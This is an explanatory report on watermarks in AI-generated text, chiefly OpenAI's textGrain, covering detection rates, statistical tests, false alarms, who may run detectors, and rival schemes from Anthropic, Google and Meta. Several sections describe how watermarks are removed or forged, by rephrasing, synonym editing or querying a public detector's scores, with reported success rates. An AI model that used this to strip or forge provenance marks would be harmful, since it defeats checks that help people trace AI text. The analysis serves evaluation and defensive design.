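If the number of columns grows fast enough with the length of the text and the budget stays large enough, textGrain's boundary becomes 2p + q = 1, the same as Gumbel-max's. A very small budget would still weaken the signal, but above a certain size, increasing the budget further does not change the boundary.

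### When adding up the scores is the best test

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee treat a fixed number of columns as textGrain's default. In that setting, OpenAI's simple sum works wherever any test can, because the watermark raises the scores slightly throughout and a sum detects that kind of shift well.

The same sum is not the best test for Gumbel-max. In the million-token example, the watermark would raise the total by about 940 points, less than its ordinary variation of 1,000, so the sum would often miss a watermark that is clear from a count of extreme values. The sum has the same weakness when textGrain has a growing number of columns and a large budget, because the signal is then concentrated in a few very high scores and hidden by the variation in ordinary ones. When p + q exceeds 1/2, the sum fails at any threshold, even where another test would succeed.

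There is a further loss even when the number of columns is fixed. If a constant share of a text stays watermarked, the chance of missing it falls exponentially with length. The sum always falls more slowly than the best possible test. If q(y) is how often the value y occurs in the edited text relative to unmarked text, the best possible rate per token is

−∫ ln q(y) dy, taken from y = 0 to y = 1.

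Suppose this relative frequency rises in a straight line from 0.8 for the lowest values to 1.2 for the highest. The best rate is then about 0.0067 and the sum's rate is 0.0049, so the sum would need roughly a third more text to make misses equally rare.

### The alternative test

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that uses the same values of Y and counts how many tokens have a value above each of several cut-offs. It needs no additional information about the model, the budget or the amount of editing. In unmarked text, about half the tokens should have a Y in the top half, a quarter in the top quarter, and so on down to a tiny fraction at the very top. The test also uses a few evenly spaced cut-offs between these.

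For each cut-off, u is the share of tokens that should lie above it by chance, and a is the share that does. If a is larger than u, the test computes

n · [a · ln(a/u) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − u))] + ln w

The first part measures how surprising the excess is. The weight w, which is below 1, corrects for trying several cut-offs. The weights add up to 1, and slightly more than half goes to the middle cut-off, where a small general shift is easiest to find. The test reports a watermark if the largest result exceeds ln(1/α), where α is the permitted false positive rate. When α is 1 per cent, this threshold is 4.6.

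A passage of 200 scored tokens has 12 cut-offs. It passes at the middle cut-off only if at least 123 of those tokens have a Y above 0.5. The guarantee on false positives holds for texts of any length. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the test reaches all of their detection boundaries and the best possible exponential rate.

### What the theorems imply for a 300-word answer

These results describe what happens as texts grow without limit. A 300-word answer has about 400 tokens, and at that length the constant factors that the theorems ignore can matter more than the exponents. One answer also has no single p or q. If 32 per cent of its positions survive editing, many different exponents could have led to that figure.

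According to the theorem on growing columns, textGrain is weaker than Gumbel-max mainly where Δ is smaller than one divided by the number of columns. With the 256 columns that Meta's researchers used, these are words to which the model gives a probability above about 99.6 per cent. Such words carry very little evidence under either scheme, so textGrain probably loses little in ordinary prose unless OpenAI uses far fewer columns.

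Meta's measurements support this. *TextSeal2* reports that, without speculative decoding, textGrain's detector found 89 per cent of 200-token answers. AutoMark, which mixes Gumbel-max's values with fresh noise, reached 91 per cent in the same test with equally varied answers. The margins of error were four and three percentage points, so the difference could be chance. But the answers were unedited, and everyday questions leave plenty of choice in wording, so the comparison does not cover the predictable, edited text in which the theorems put textGrain at a disadvantage.

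The alternative test can find fewer marked passages than the sum at 200 tokens. For passages with an average score of 1.2, in which higher values of Y become steadily more common, the sum finds about two-thirds at a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, and the alternative test finds roughly 40 per cent. At 400 tokens, the figures are about 93 and 80 per cent. The alternative test finds fewer because its threshold is stricter than it needs to be. It requires at least 123 of 200 tokens to be above the middle, which would happen in fewer than one in a thousand unmarked texts, while the nominal rate permits one in a hundred.

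OpenAI could set a less cautious threshold by simulating unmarked scores, which would reduce the gap and might close it. The paper contains no experiments, and its guarantees assume fresh random values at every scored position. It is not known whether they extend to text with repeated context windows. Based on these theorems, OpenAI therefore has little reason to replace the sum for ordinary answers of a few hundred words. The alternative is more useful for long, heavily edited documents, especially if OpenAI uses many columns.

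## How often the watermark is found, by length, subject and editing

OpenAI tested textGrain on unedited passages and on passages in which it had swapped some words for synonyms. All its results use a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. 樊 reports these detection rates:

| Passages | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens, unedited | about 95% |
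| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| Editing test, synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
| Editing test, synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |

The editing test probably used a different set of passages, since the detector found the watermark in 92 per cent of them before editing, compared with 95 per cent of the psychology passages of the same length.

The watermark was found less often in mathematics. OpenAI called detection "substantially lower" for content with less flexibility in word choice, but Rijo notes that the company's page shows the results in a chart and gives no percentages in the text. OpenAI also wrote, without giving figures, that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including Google's SynthID-Text.

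It is unclear how many passages OpenAI tested, in which languages, and with what entropy budget. The budget matters most, because if ChatGPT runs with a smaller one than the tests did, its text will be harder to detect than these numbers suggest.

### Length

The detector misses about one in five psychology passages at 200 tokens and one in twenty at 400 tokens. The shortest answers that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to mark are roughly 200 tokens long.

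Much of what people copy from ChatGPT is shorter still. An average score of about 1.22 per token roughly reproduces both detection rates for psychology text. At that average, the detector would find the watermark in about 40 per cent of 100-token passages, the length of a short email, and 18 per cent of 50-token passages, the length of a brief product review. These figures are extrapolations, not OpenAI's measurements. An unedited 750-word essay in the same kind of prose would almost always test positive.

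### Subject matter

The watermark is easier to find in text about psychology than in solutions to equations. An explanation of why people procrastinate can take many forms, but after "2x = 6, so x =", the model has only one sensible continuation.

Tests of Meta's rebuilt version of textGrain suggest that the watermark may be much harder to find in mathematics answers than in everyday ones. *TextSeal2* reports that, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector found 3 per cent of answers to competition mathematics problems from their first 256 tokens, 22 per cent from 1,024 and 38 per cent from 2,048. With the same entropy budget and method of speculative decoding, it found 89 per cent of answers to everyday questions from 200 tokens. The formula for the sum test implies that an average token in the mathematics answers carried about a fifth as much signal as one in the everyday answers,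 so equal certainty would take more than 20 times as much text.

Program code is also difficult, as *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* points out. Meta's textGrain detector found just under half of short Python answers at the more lenient rate of 1 per cent. The problem is common to text watermarks. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy, and found that the methods had difficulty performing consistently across the levels.

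A text's subject is only a rough guide to its entropy, though. There is little room for the watermark in a psychology answer that recites official diagnostic criteria, but plenty in a mathematics answer on the history of zero. OpenAI's 95 per cent figure for its sample of psychology passages therefore doesn't apply to every psychology text.

Detection also depends on the model's *temperature*, which many APIs let developers choose. It controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, a 70/30 choice becomes 77/23, and at zero the model always writes its most likely token, which leaves no entropy for a watermark to use. Developers often lower the temperature to get more predictable answers. When Meta's researchers lowered it from 1 to 0.7, detection of textGrain in 200-token answers fell from 91 to 55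 per cent.

### Why a few synonyms cost so much

Each changed token also alters the context windows of the next few. Suppose ChatGPT wrote "For the weekend we rented a cabin near the lake", and someone changes "rented" to "hired". With a three-token window, the detector now works with these inputs:

| Token | Context window | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| hired | the weekend we | lost, because the generator chose "rented" |
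| a | weekend we **hired** | lost |
| cabin | we **hired** a | lost |
| near | **hired** a cabin | lost |
| the | a cabin near | intact |

One new word has cost four scores.

If someone replaces a share *e* of the tokens at random and the window holds L tokens, a position keeps its signal with probability

(1 − e)^(L + 1)

In a 400-token passage with a three-token window, 40 changes spoil about 138 scores, leaving 66 per cent intact. With 100 changes, about 273 scores are spoiled and 32 per cent remain intact.

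Losing a third of the signal makes detection much less likely because a typical marked passage scores only a little above the threshold. At an average of 1.2 points per token, the expected total is 32 points above the threshold. Replacing a tenth of the tokens removes about 28 points, and replacing a quarter removes about 55.

The length of textGrain's own window is unclear, so the three tokens are only an illustration. But the same arithmetic gives a different decline for each length, which OpenAI's results can be set against. All the rows below start from the same average of 1.2, which means detection of about 93 per cent before editing:

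| Context window | After 10% of tokens change | After 25% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 78% | 44% |
| 2 tokens | 68% | 24% |
| 3 tokens | 58% | 14% |
| 4 tokens | 48% | 8% |
| OpenAI's measurement | 66% | 17% |

OpenAI's figures fall between the rows for two and three tokens, which is consistent with a short window. They aren't enough to determine its length, because OpenAI replaced words, which may each contain several tokens, and synonyms are easier to find for "rented" than for "the". Passages also differ in how strong their signal is before editing. Still, a short window could explain the steep drop from 92 to 17 per cent without any special weakness in textGrain.

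The arithmetic also assumes that the changes are scattered, as when an editor adjusts a word in every sentence. If the editor instead rewrites one run of 40 tokens in a 400-token text, such as the introduction, the detector loses 43 scores, those of the 40 new tokens and the three just after them. It would then find the watermark about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for 40 scattered changes and the same three-token window.

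### What happens to the mark in ordinary use

The evidence is best for an answer that someone pastes whole into an email, because OpenAI's rates for unedited text apply to it directly.

Changing the font makes no difference, but some reformatting alters the characters. Chatbots typically mark bold text with asterisks, which the chat window does not show. If the generator counted the asterisks as tokens and they are lost when someone copies the answer, each missing asterisk changes the windows of the next three tokens. In the example above, losing ten asterisks from a 400-token answer would lower detection from about 93 to 88 per cent. A word processor that turns straight quotation marks into curly ones has a similar small effect. It is unclear whether OpenAI's detector corrects for such changes before it scores a text.

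Quoting only part of an answer makes detection less likely, mainly because the text is shorter. Going by OpenAI's psychology results, copying half of a 400-token answer lowers the chance of detection from about 95 to 80 per cent. Two copied sentences are usually too short for the detector to find the watermark.

The effect of proofreading depends on who does it. A person who corrects one token in fifty of a 400-token ChatGPT draft would lower the detection rate only from about 93 to 89 per cent. When ChatGPT proofreads a person's text, it mostly copies. If it chose 40 of the 400 tokens freely, and these averaged 1.4 points while the rest averaged 1, the detector would find the watermark in about 6 per cent of such texts, not far above the 1 per cent of unmarked texts in which it reports one.

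The detector will usually miss text in which an OpenAI model has only polished a sentence or two, although 樊 writes that such text also gets the watermark.

Mixing ChatGPT's text with other writing makes the watermark harder to detect. If someone adds 200 tokens of their own to 200 tokens from ChatGPT, the expected total is 440, and the chance of detection is about 35 per cent, compared with about two-thirds for the ChatGPT part alone. The added text leaves the marked words unchanged but raises the threshold. Similarly, a 400-token ChatGPT section would test positive 93 per cent of the time on its own, but a 2,000-token report containing it would do so only about 29 per cent of the time.

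A detector can recover some of this by searching for the marked part. Meta's program tests overlapping stretches of several lengths, applies a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, and picks out the stretches with the strongest signal. On the 2,000-token report, it would run about 80 tests using stretches of at least 100 tokens, so each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.0125 per cent to keep the overall rate at 1 per cent. If one stretch matched the ChatGPT section exactly, the chance of finding it would be about 55 per cent. Before Weijie Su joined OpenAI, Su's research group worked on estimating how much of a mixed text carries a watermark, according to 机器之心. It is unclear whether OpenAI's detector uses either method.

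OpenAI lists translation as a cause of missed textGrain marks, without giving a detection rate. Translation was also one of its reasons in 2024 for holding back its earlier watermark. Translating a text can remove the mark even when no one is trying to hide the text's origin. For example, a reader whose browser translates a marked English web page into German sees text without the mark. If ChatGPT makes the translation with the watermark switched on, however, the German text carries a new mark, even if a person or another company's model wrote the original.

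Rewording by another model is nearly as destructive. When Meta's researchers had a small open model paraphrase 200-token answers, detection of their textGrain fell from 91 to 5 per cent, even though the paraphrases stayed in English. The result also depends on which model does the rewording. If that model adds its own company's watermark, it replaces OpenAI's mark with one that OpenAI's detector can't read.

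Ordinary use can therefore leave detection unaffected, almost eliminate it, or have an effect anywhere in between. OpenAI acknowledged that strong performance in ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use". The average drop in detection depends on how often people edit ChatGPT's text before sharing it, which OpenAI's tests don't measure.

### Is a mark worth having if people can remove it?

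*Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026), published a month before the EU's transparency rules took effect, argues that this weakness has no technical fix. A program can hide a mark in the noise of a digital image, which the eye ignores, but text has almost nowhere comparable to hide one. A watermark like SynthID-Text has to be encoded in the choice between words of similar meaning, so rewording the text removes it. Even a fairly weak model without a watermark can do the rewording, and Goedecke expects easy tools that let people with no technical knowledge do it too.

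Goedecke gives two supporting arguments that are less convincing for textGrain. One is that the public will have a free testing tool, so people can keep adjusting a text until it tests negative. OpenAI has kept its detector from the public, and Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, cites this risk in the interview with 樊. People can still reword a text without the detector, but they will be unsure whether they have changed enough.

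textGrain depends on a secret key, so OpenAI can publish the method, as it plans to, and keep the key to itself. The other objection is that the law's demand for interoperable marks would force companies to publish watermarking methods that work only if they stay secret. A person who wants to remove the mark doesn't need the code, since rewording works just as well without it.

The central argument holds despite both replies, and textGrain does badly by a standard its own designers have endorsed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can We Still Detect AI-Generated Content?* describes earlier research by a group that included Li. The researchers argued that an effective watermark must be hard to remove without changing the meaning of the text. Synonyms change the meaning only slightly, yet in OpenAI's own test, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms removed most of the chance of detection.

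Goedecke's "always" is harder to establish than the claim about present methods. Li suggests research into watermarks in the meaning of a text, for example in how its argument proceeds, which could survive a change of words, and into detectors that combine the watermark with other statistical features of AI writing. Li expects practical difficulties with both. One foreseeable difficulty is that a mark in the argument would have much less room, because a 300-word answer contains hundreds of choices of token but only a handful of choices about the order of its points. The forum post *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* reaches a similar conclusion about text watermarks in general. It examines the smallest amount of text that could hold one and finds that making a watermark robust makes it considerably less efficient. A mark might therefore survive rewording in a long report but be impractical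 for an email.

Li doesn't dispute that careful rewriting defeats textGrain. In the same interview, Li describes its main practical use as catching people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* had similarly proposed that watermarks in general should make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content remains identifiable. It expected them to work mainly for popular models and be of limited use where the stakes are high.

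So Goedecke and Li largely agree about what the watermark can do. They differ over whether unaltered text is worth marking, and that depends on how much of it there is. Suppose people pass on 70 of every 100 marked 400-token texts unchanged, replace a tenth of the words in 20, and have another model reword 10. At rates of 92, 66 and 5 per cent, the detector would find about 78 of the 100. If removal tools became common and people reworded 50, lightly edited 20 and left 30 alone, it would find about 43. (Only the detection rates come from tests, and the one for reworded text comes from Meta's shorter passages.)

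Even a 43 per cent detection rate could help a researcher track whether ChatGPT text is becoming more common on a review site, provided the reviews are long enough and editing habits stay fairly stable. It would be much less useful against a propaganda campaign, whose organisers have a strong reason to reword what they publish. Students who paste in long essays are easy to detect if they don't know about the watermark, but may be harder to detect once they do. Detection rates in classrooms could therefore fall as more students learn about it, even if OpenAI doesn't change the software.

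## What a detection proves, and who may run the detector

When textGrain's detector reports a watermark, the words of a passage match OpenAI's key better than would normally happen by chance. Most likely, the passage went through an OpenAI model with the watermark switched on. The detection does not by itself show that ChatGPT wrote the passage, much less that a student cheated.

### What a positive result leaves out

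A positive result doesn't show how much of the work a person did. If a student pastes in the assignment and hands in ChatGPT's answer, the text will probably test positive. An essay that a student wrote alone and only had ChatGPT translate may also test positive.

A positive result doesn't show that the model made the statement in the text, either. Suppose ChatGPT writes 300 words on a medicine and calls it unsafe in pregnancy, and someone changes "unsafe" to "safe". The edit affects only a few of about 400 scores, so the passage will almost certainly still test positive. Researchers call this a piggyback attack, and it requires neither the key nor a detector. According to *DHMark* (2026), a proposal for a watermark that outsiders can verify, a detection of its watermark shows that a text contains evidence of an authorised mark, but not whether the document is intact.

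A detection does not establish whether the text is true, because the key makes some words more likely than others regardless of the facts. Nor does it establish who owns the text, which depends on copyright law, contracts and what each person contributed.

A person who hands in a marked text may never have used ChatGPT. They might have copied a colleague's template or quoted a reply from a shop's customer-service bot that runs on an OpenAI model. According to Rijo, OpenAI's tool doesn't identify the user who generated a text.

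### What a negative result leaves open

The detector will usually find nothing in text that a person wrote alone. It will also usually find nothing in the following:

- ChatGPT text from outside the EU or from before the rollout, and text from an API product whose developer left the watermark off
- text from another company's model
- marked text that is very short, leaves little choice of words, or has since gone through heavy editing or translation

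A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Drafts and notes are better evidence for someone who has to prove that they wrote an essay.

Running a text through every company's detector would close some of these gaps, but it would add false alarms, as trying several keys does. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, about 5 per cent of unmarked texts will trigger at least one. The law firm Freshfields describes a possible remedy in the EU's Code of Practice, a shared detector run by a consortium of companies, so that nobody has to try each one separately. This would save time but wouldn't by itself reduce false alarms.

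### How many alarms are false

A false positive rate of 1 per cent doesn't mean that 99 per cent of alarms are right. That depends on how many of the tested passages carry the mark in the first place, a figure known as the *base rate*. Take 1,000 passages of 400 tokens, and use OpenAI's detection rates of 95 per cent for unedited psychology text and 17 per cent after synonyms replace a quarter of the words:

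| Marked passages among the 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, unedited | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 10, unedited | about 10 | about 10 | 49% |
| 100, a quarter of the words replaced | 17 | 9 | 65% |

The detector behaves identically in the first two rows, which differ only in the number of marked passages. That difference is enough to make an alarm fairly convincing in the first row but about as likely to be false as true in the second.

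The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

For unedited text, the last factor is 95. If one passage in ten is marked, the odds that a given passage is marked are 1 to 9 before an alarm and 95 to 9 after it. If one in a hundred is marked, the odds are 1 to 99 before an alarm and 95 to 99, or about even, after it. For text with a quarter of its words replaced, the factor is only 17.

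Negative results can also mislead. In the first row, only five of the 896 passages that test negative are marked, so a negative result lowers the chance that a passage is marked from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. In the third row, where the text is heavily edited, 83 of 974 are marked, so a negative result lowers the chance only to 8.5 per cent.

The analysis above treats every detection as equally strong evidence, which ignores how far each score exceeds the threshold. For 400 scored tokens, the threshold is 448 points. A typical marked psychology passage would score about 488, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high. A score of 488 is therefore far better evidence of the watermark than a score of 449, although the detector reports "yes" for both.

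### A teacher, an editor and an employer

A teacher who tests 30 essays from a class in which nobody used ChatGPT has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A student who submits 40 honest pieces of work has a 33 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A university that tested 10,000 essays by honest students would have about 100 false alarms to investigate.

But the teacher may have good reason to expect more than the occasional watermarked essay. If half the class pasted in ChatGPT's answers unedited, about 99 per cent of alarms will be correct. Even when an alarm is correct, the student may have used ChatGPT in a way the school allows, so the teacher still has to ask how the student wrote the essay.

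Testing a second piece of the student's work can help a lot. Two given unmarked essays will both be flagged about once in 10,000 times if the results are independent. The results aren't independent if the student reused paragraphs, because the same words after the same context windows get the same scores.

The table's second row applies to a magazine where one submission in a hundred is watermarked. If the editor rejected every submission the detector flagged, the magazine would turn away about as many writers who didn't use ChatGPT as writers who did. The detector might also flag an article about chatbots because it quotes ChatGPT at length. The editor has to check the facts whatever the result.

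The editor's one advantage is the length of the article. A 2,000-word article has about 2,700 tokens. If ChatGPT wrote all of it and the average score is 1.2, the detector could have a false positive rate of one in a million and still flag such an article nearly every time. The base rate would then hardly matter. But the editor would need to see the score or choose the threshold, and the writer could remove most of this advantage by replacing a quarter of the words.

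The third row is probably the most realistic for an employer who reads cover letters, because applicants revise what they send. An employer who rejects everyone whose letter tests positive would turn away 9 people who didn't use ChatGPT and 17 who did. Another 83 who used it would get through because they edited more thoroughly or were luckier. The test would be a poor way to choose staff even if the employer had a good reason to object to ChatGPT.

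### Who may use OpenAI's detector

None of these three people can currently run the test without OpenAI's approval. During the first phase, OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations get access. It is unclear whether a university's examinations office or a company that screens essays for plagiarism would count as an expert organisation. Rijo reports that the tool shows only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. It doesn't reveal prompts or conversations.

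OpenAI says it is keeping the tool off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The base rates support this concern. Restricting access may keep the results from people who would treat every detection as proof of ChatGPT use, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. An approved organisation could make the same mistake, and its judgement would carry more authority.

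By contrast, anyone can use OpenAI's verification tool for images and audio. OpenAI introduced the tool for images in May 2026, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and extended it to audio in July. Developers can also build the checks into their own software.

The Code of Practice makes a similar distinction. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, reads it as requiring companies to give the public a free way to check for their marks, through a published standard, software or an online service. Free-form text is the exception. The Code permits companies to restrict detection there to specialists but does not require it, so OpenAI could open its text detector to everyone without breaking the Code. PLMJ goes further than the Code when it writes that detection "will be restricted to specialists".

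### The case for letting everyone check

One argument for a public detector is that nobody should have to take the provider's word. *PVMark* (2025), which proposes a way to audit watermark detection, raises the concern that the public will find a confidential test less credible. The company that runs the test may also have a stake in the result. If a newspaper attributed a harmful text to ChatGPT, OpenAI would judge whether its own model had produced it. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) also mentions that a provider could falsely certify texts as its own. Public detection would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop the provider from selling unmarked ghostwriting to favoured customers.

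Fairness to the accused is a stronger argument, at least for ordinary people. A student with a positive result can't repeat the test, confirm that the university submitted the right file, or find out whether the score was just above the threshold. In OpenAI's April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, 69 per cent believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2024).

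PVMark addresses part of this problem with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The company keeps its key secret but issues a proof with each result, which anyone can use to check that the detector ran correctly. This would protect the student against a careless or dishonest test, but not against a false positive, because a detector can run correctly and still flag text that a person wrote.

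### What a public detector would give an attacker

The usual objection to a public detector is that people would use it to attack the watermark. They could remove the watermark by repeatedly editing and testing the text, as Goedecke expects, or forge it by adding the signal to text that OpenAI's model didn't write, for example to blame OpenAI for it. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* warns that outsiders could work out how the mark is made and then flood the internet with forgeries. It argues that public keys partly defeat the purpose of watermarking.

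A public detector doesn't have to reveal the key, however, and the danger depends on what it returns. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured the danger instead of assuming it. The researchers, from Meta and the University of Maryland, had a small open model answer 1,000 everyday questions from a Reddit collection, with answers of about 360 tokens on average. They attacked the marked answers to remove the watermark and attacked answers by people to forge it. The detector used a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With an ordinary Gumbel-max watermark and a single key, the attacks succeeded this often:

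| What the attacker sees | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by editing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| "Yes" or "no" | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Every token's score | 99.9% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |

A detector that answers only "yes" or "no" is almost no use to a forger, because the answer stays "no" until the forgery is finished. It does help an attacker who is removing the watermark know when to stop. But rephrasing removed the mark from most texts without a detector, which weakens the usual reason for keeping the detector secret. If the detector also reveals token scores, an attacker can see which words to replace and which replacements to choose. Milis and colleagues rule out publishing a detector that reveals these scores for the whole watermark.

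Returning a p-value for the whole text is almost as risky as returning every word's score. An attacker can submit the text with and without a word and work out that word's score from the difference. This takes many more queries, so a limit on queries would help. But withholding the text's exact score would be unfair to an accused student, because it is what the student most needs to see. A university with access to the score could show it to the student in a disputed case without making it public.

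An attacker can forge a watermark without a detector by collecting many marked texts and learning the pattern from them. When Milis and colleagues tried this on Meta's TextSeal watermark, it succeeded on most texts with a context window of two tokens, but on at most 3 per cent with three. OpenAI's editing results are consistent with either length. The choice could matter a good deal for textGrain's resistance to this attack, but nobody seems to have tested it.

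### One public key and one private key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that uses two keys. For each token, the generator picks one of the two keys with equal probability and uses it to choose the token. The company publishes a detector that uses only the first key, so anyone can test for that half of the signal. It keeps the second key secret and can test for both halves together.

The private key also helps the company recognise tampering. In a genuine marked text, both keys give similar total scores because each guided about half the tokens. In an unmarked text, both totals should be close to the number of tokens. An attacker who uses the public detector as a guide changes mainly the public score, so the two totals are no longer similar.

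If a forger edits a person's 220-token text until its public score reaches 320, the private score stays near 220 because the forger can't see it. In unedited human writing, the gap between the two scores normally varies by about 21 points, so a gap of 100 is very suspicious. To test the gap, the program randomly flips the sign of the difference between the scores at each position, and repeats this 50,000 times. If almost none of these randomized versions has a total gap as large as the real text's, the program reports tampering.

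The private check first tests the combined score for a watermark, then compares the two keys. It reports a forgery if a watermarked text has too much public signal, and a removal if an unwatermarked text has too little.

To find the worst case, Milis and colleagues gave attackers every token's public score. Across 15 forgery attacks, an average of 52.5 per cent of the texts fooled the public detector, but only 9.3 per cent also passed both private stages. Heavier editing often made forgeries less likely to pass the private check. When attackers changed up to 20 per cent of the words, 99.3 per cent of the forgeries fooled the public detector and 18.8 per cent passed the private check. At 40 per cent, almost all fooled the public detector and none passed the private check.

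A more careful forger did much better by going somewhat past the public threshold but stopping before the gap became obvious. At best, 44.7 per cent of these forgeries passed both private stages. The averages therefore slightly understate the risk, because an attacker who knows about the second key will choose the best method. The attack requires detailed scores, though. If the public detector returns only "yes" or "no", forgery succeeds at about the level of chance.

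With the second key in place, detailed scores helped only those who wanted to remove the watermark while changing very little of the text. When attackers edited 10 per cent of the words, access to the scores raised the removal rate from 6.7 to 32.4 per cent, even after the private check. When attackers rephrased the text, access lowered the rate from about 82 to 63 per cent, because using the public scores to guide the rephrasing left traces. An attacker who mainly wants to remove the watermark would do better to rephrase the text without using the detector.

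The scheme weakens the public test. Before any attack, the public detector missed 9 per cent of the full-length marked answers, compared with 1.7 per cent for both keys together. Given only the first 100 tokens, it found the mark in 25 per cent of answers, compared with 58 per cent for both keys. The scheme also introduces a new kind of false accusation, because the private check could wrongly indicate that someone had removed a watermark from a text that never had one. This roughly doubles the rate of false flags on human writing, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

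OpenAI had announced textGrain only days before the paper came out, so the experiments don't include it. OpenAI's psychology results fit an average of about 1.22 points per token, which allows a rough estimate of what a split would do. If each key guided half the tokens, the public key's average would fall to 1.11. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the public detector would then find about 40 per cent of 400-token psychology passages, instead of the 95 per cent that OpenAI measured with one key. It would find about 20 per cent of 200-token passages. Many people would probably misread these negative results as proof of human writing.

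A split key therefore looks more useful for long documents than for emails, and it leaves the hardest disputes to the company. If someone claims that a positive result comes from a forgery, only the holder of the private key can check, and unless others can audit that check, the accused must still take the company's word. A simpler first step would be a public service for OpenAI's existing watermark that returns only "yes" or "no", rejects short passages and limits the number of queries. It would keep the full strength of the signal and give forgers little help. Students could use it to learn whether their own work tests positive, but cheats could also use it to edit their text until it tests negative.

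### Privacy

OpenAI's detector for watermarked ChatGPT text doesn't return a user's identity, and the test needs only one shared key. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark for Claude also doesn't encode the customer's identity, the prompt or data about the conversation.

A company could in principle give each user a separate key, so that the watermark identified who generated a text. There is no sign that OpenAI does this. The method would also work badly for short texts. With 500 million users, the detector would have to try 500 million keys, and keeping the overall chance of a false match at 1 per cent would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 50 billion for each test. At an average score of 1.2, a text would need around 1,200 tokens, or 900 words, for even a 50 per cent chance of detection. OpenAI could trace a distinctive passage more easily by searching whatever conversations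 it has stored, which doesn't require a watermark.

Detection poses a more immediate privacy problem for the person who wrote the text. If a teacher submits an essay to an online detector, or an employer submits a job application, the company that runs the detector receives writing that may contain names, health details or opinions, and the author may not know this. According to Freshfields, the Code requires the detection service to comply with EU data protection law, and the company must either host it in the EU or let people run it locally.

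A local detector would keep the essay on the teacher's own computer, but the program has to contain a key, and anyone who extracts the key can calculate every token's score. In Meta's experiments, forgery was easiest with that level of access. An online service that returns "yes" or "no" protects the watermark better, but people have to send it the text. If OpenAI ever opens its detector to schools, a short retention period and a ban on training on submitted essays would matter more to most students than whether the watermark could identify them.

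## How Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral mark their text

In July 2025 Google was the only one of seven AI companies that watermarked its chatbot's text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, found no text watermark at Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, and listed OpenAI's as unreleased research. Since then Anthropic has marked Claude's text, OpenAI has announced textGrain, and Meta and the French company Mistral have published their own designs. The marks differ in how much text they cover, who can test for them, and how they keep answers varied.

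### Google and Anthropic

Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, which picks words through a tournament between candidates. InfoQ reports that Google has also released an open-source version for Hugging Face's software, which many developers use to run downloadable models. Developers who install it choose new keys, so the code doesn't help test for Gemini's mark. Google has an online detector for that, but only a limited group had access in July 2025.

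Claude's watermark is a version of the same method. In August 2026, Anthropic compared it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is just as unpredictable for them, but someone with a record of the moves could work out afterwards that they came from pi. Unlike pi, Anthropic's key is secret. The company saw no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers in its own tests. For evidence from users, it relies on ratings Google DeepMind collected for Gemini.

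Anthropic began with models launched from 2 August and has since added older ones. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. The mark applies in Claude's apps, in its programming tools, in the API and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Six of the older models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the temperature or other sampling settings. A company that lowered the temperature of its Claude-based assistant a year ago for steadier answers could be sending out unmarked text without knowing it.

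Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and access requires approval. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that need to check their own output. This list is more specific than OpenAI's offer to approved researchers and "expert organizations", so a university's examinations office, for example, can tell that it may apply.

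Anthropic's two pages don't include a detection rate, so Claude's mark is hard to compare with textGrain. The nearest substitute is Meta's test of SynthID-Text on a small open model.

### Worldwide or only in the EU

OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, while Anthropic marks Claude's everywhere. OpenAI started with one region to learn from experience there. Anthropic wrote that it was marking text globally at launch because it had no "durable way to scope it by region", and that it would keep looking at other approaches. Neither company argued that worldwide marking is right or wrong in itself, so either could later change its coverage.

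Anthropic didn't explain why limiting the mark to a region is difficult, but it's probably because the company often can't see where the text goes. A company can estimate where the users of its own chatbot live, but when its model runs inside another firm's app, only that firm knows its customers. OpenAI leaves this problem to the developers. Rijo reports that its API customers are to "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations", a choice Anthropic doesn't give its own API customers.

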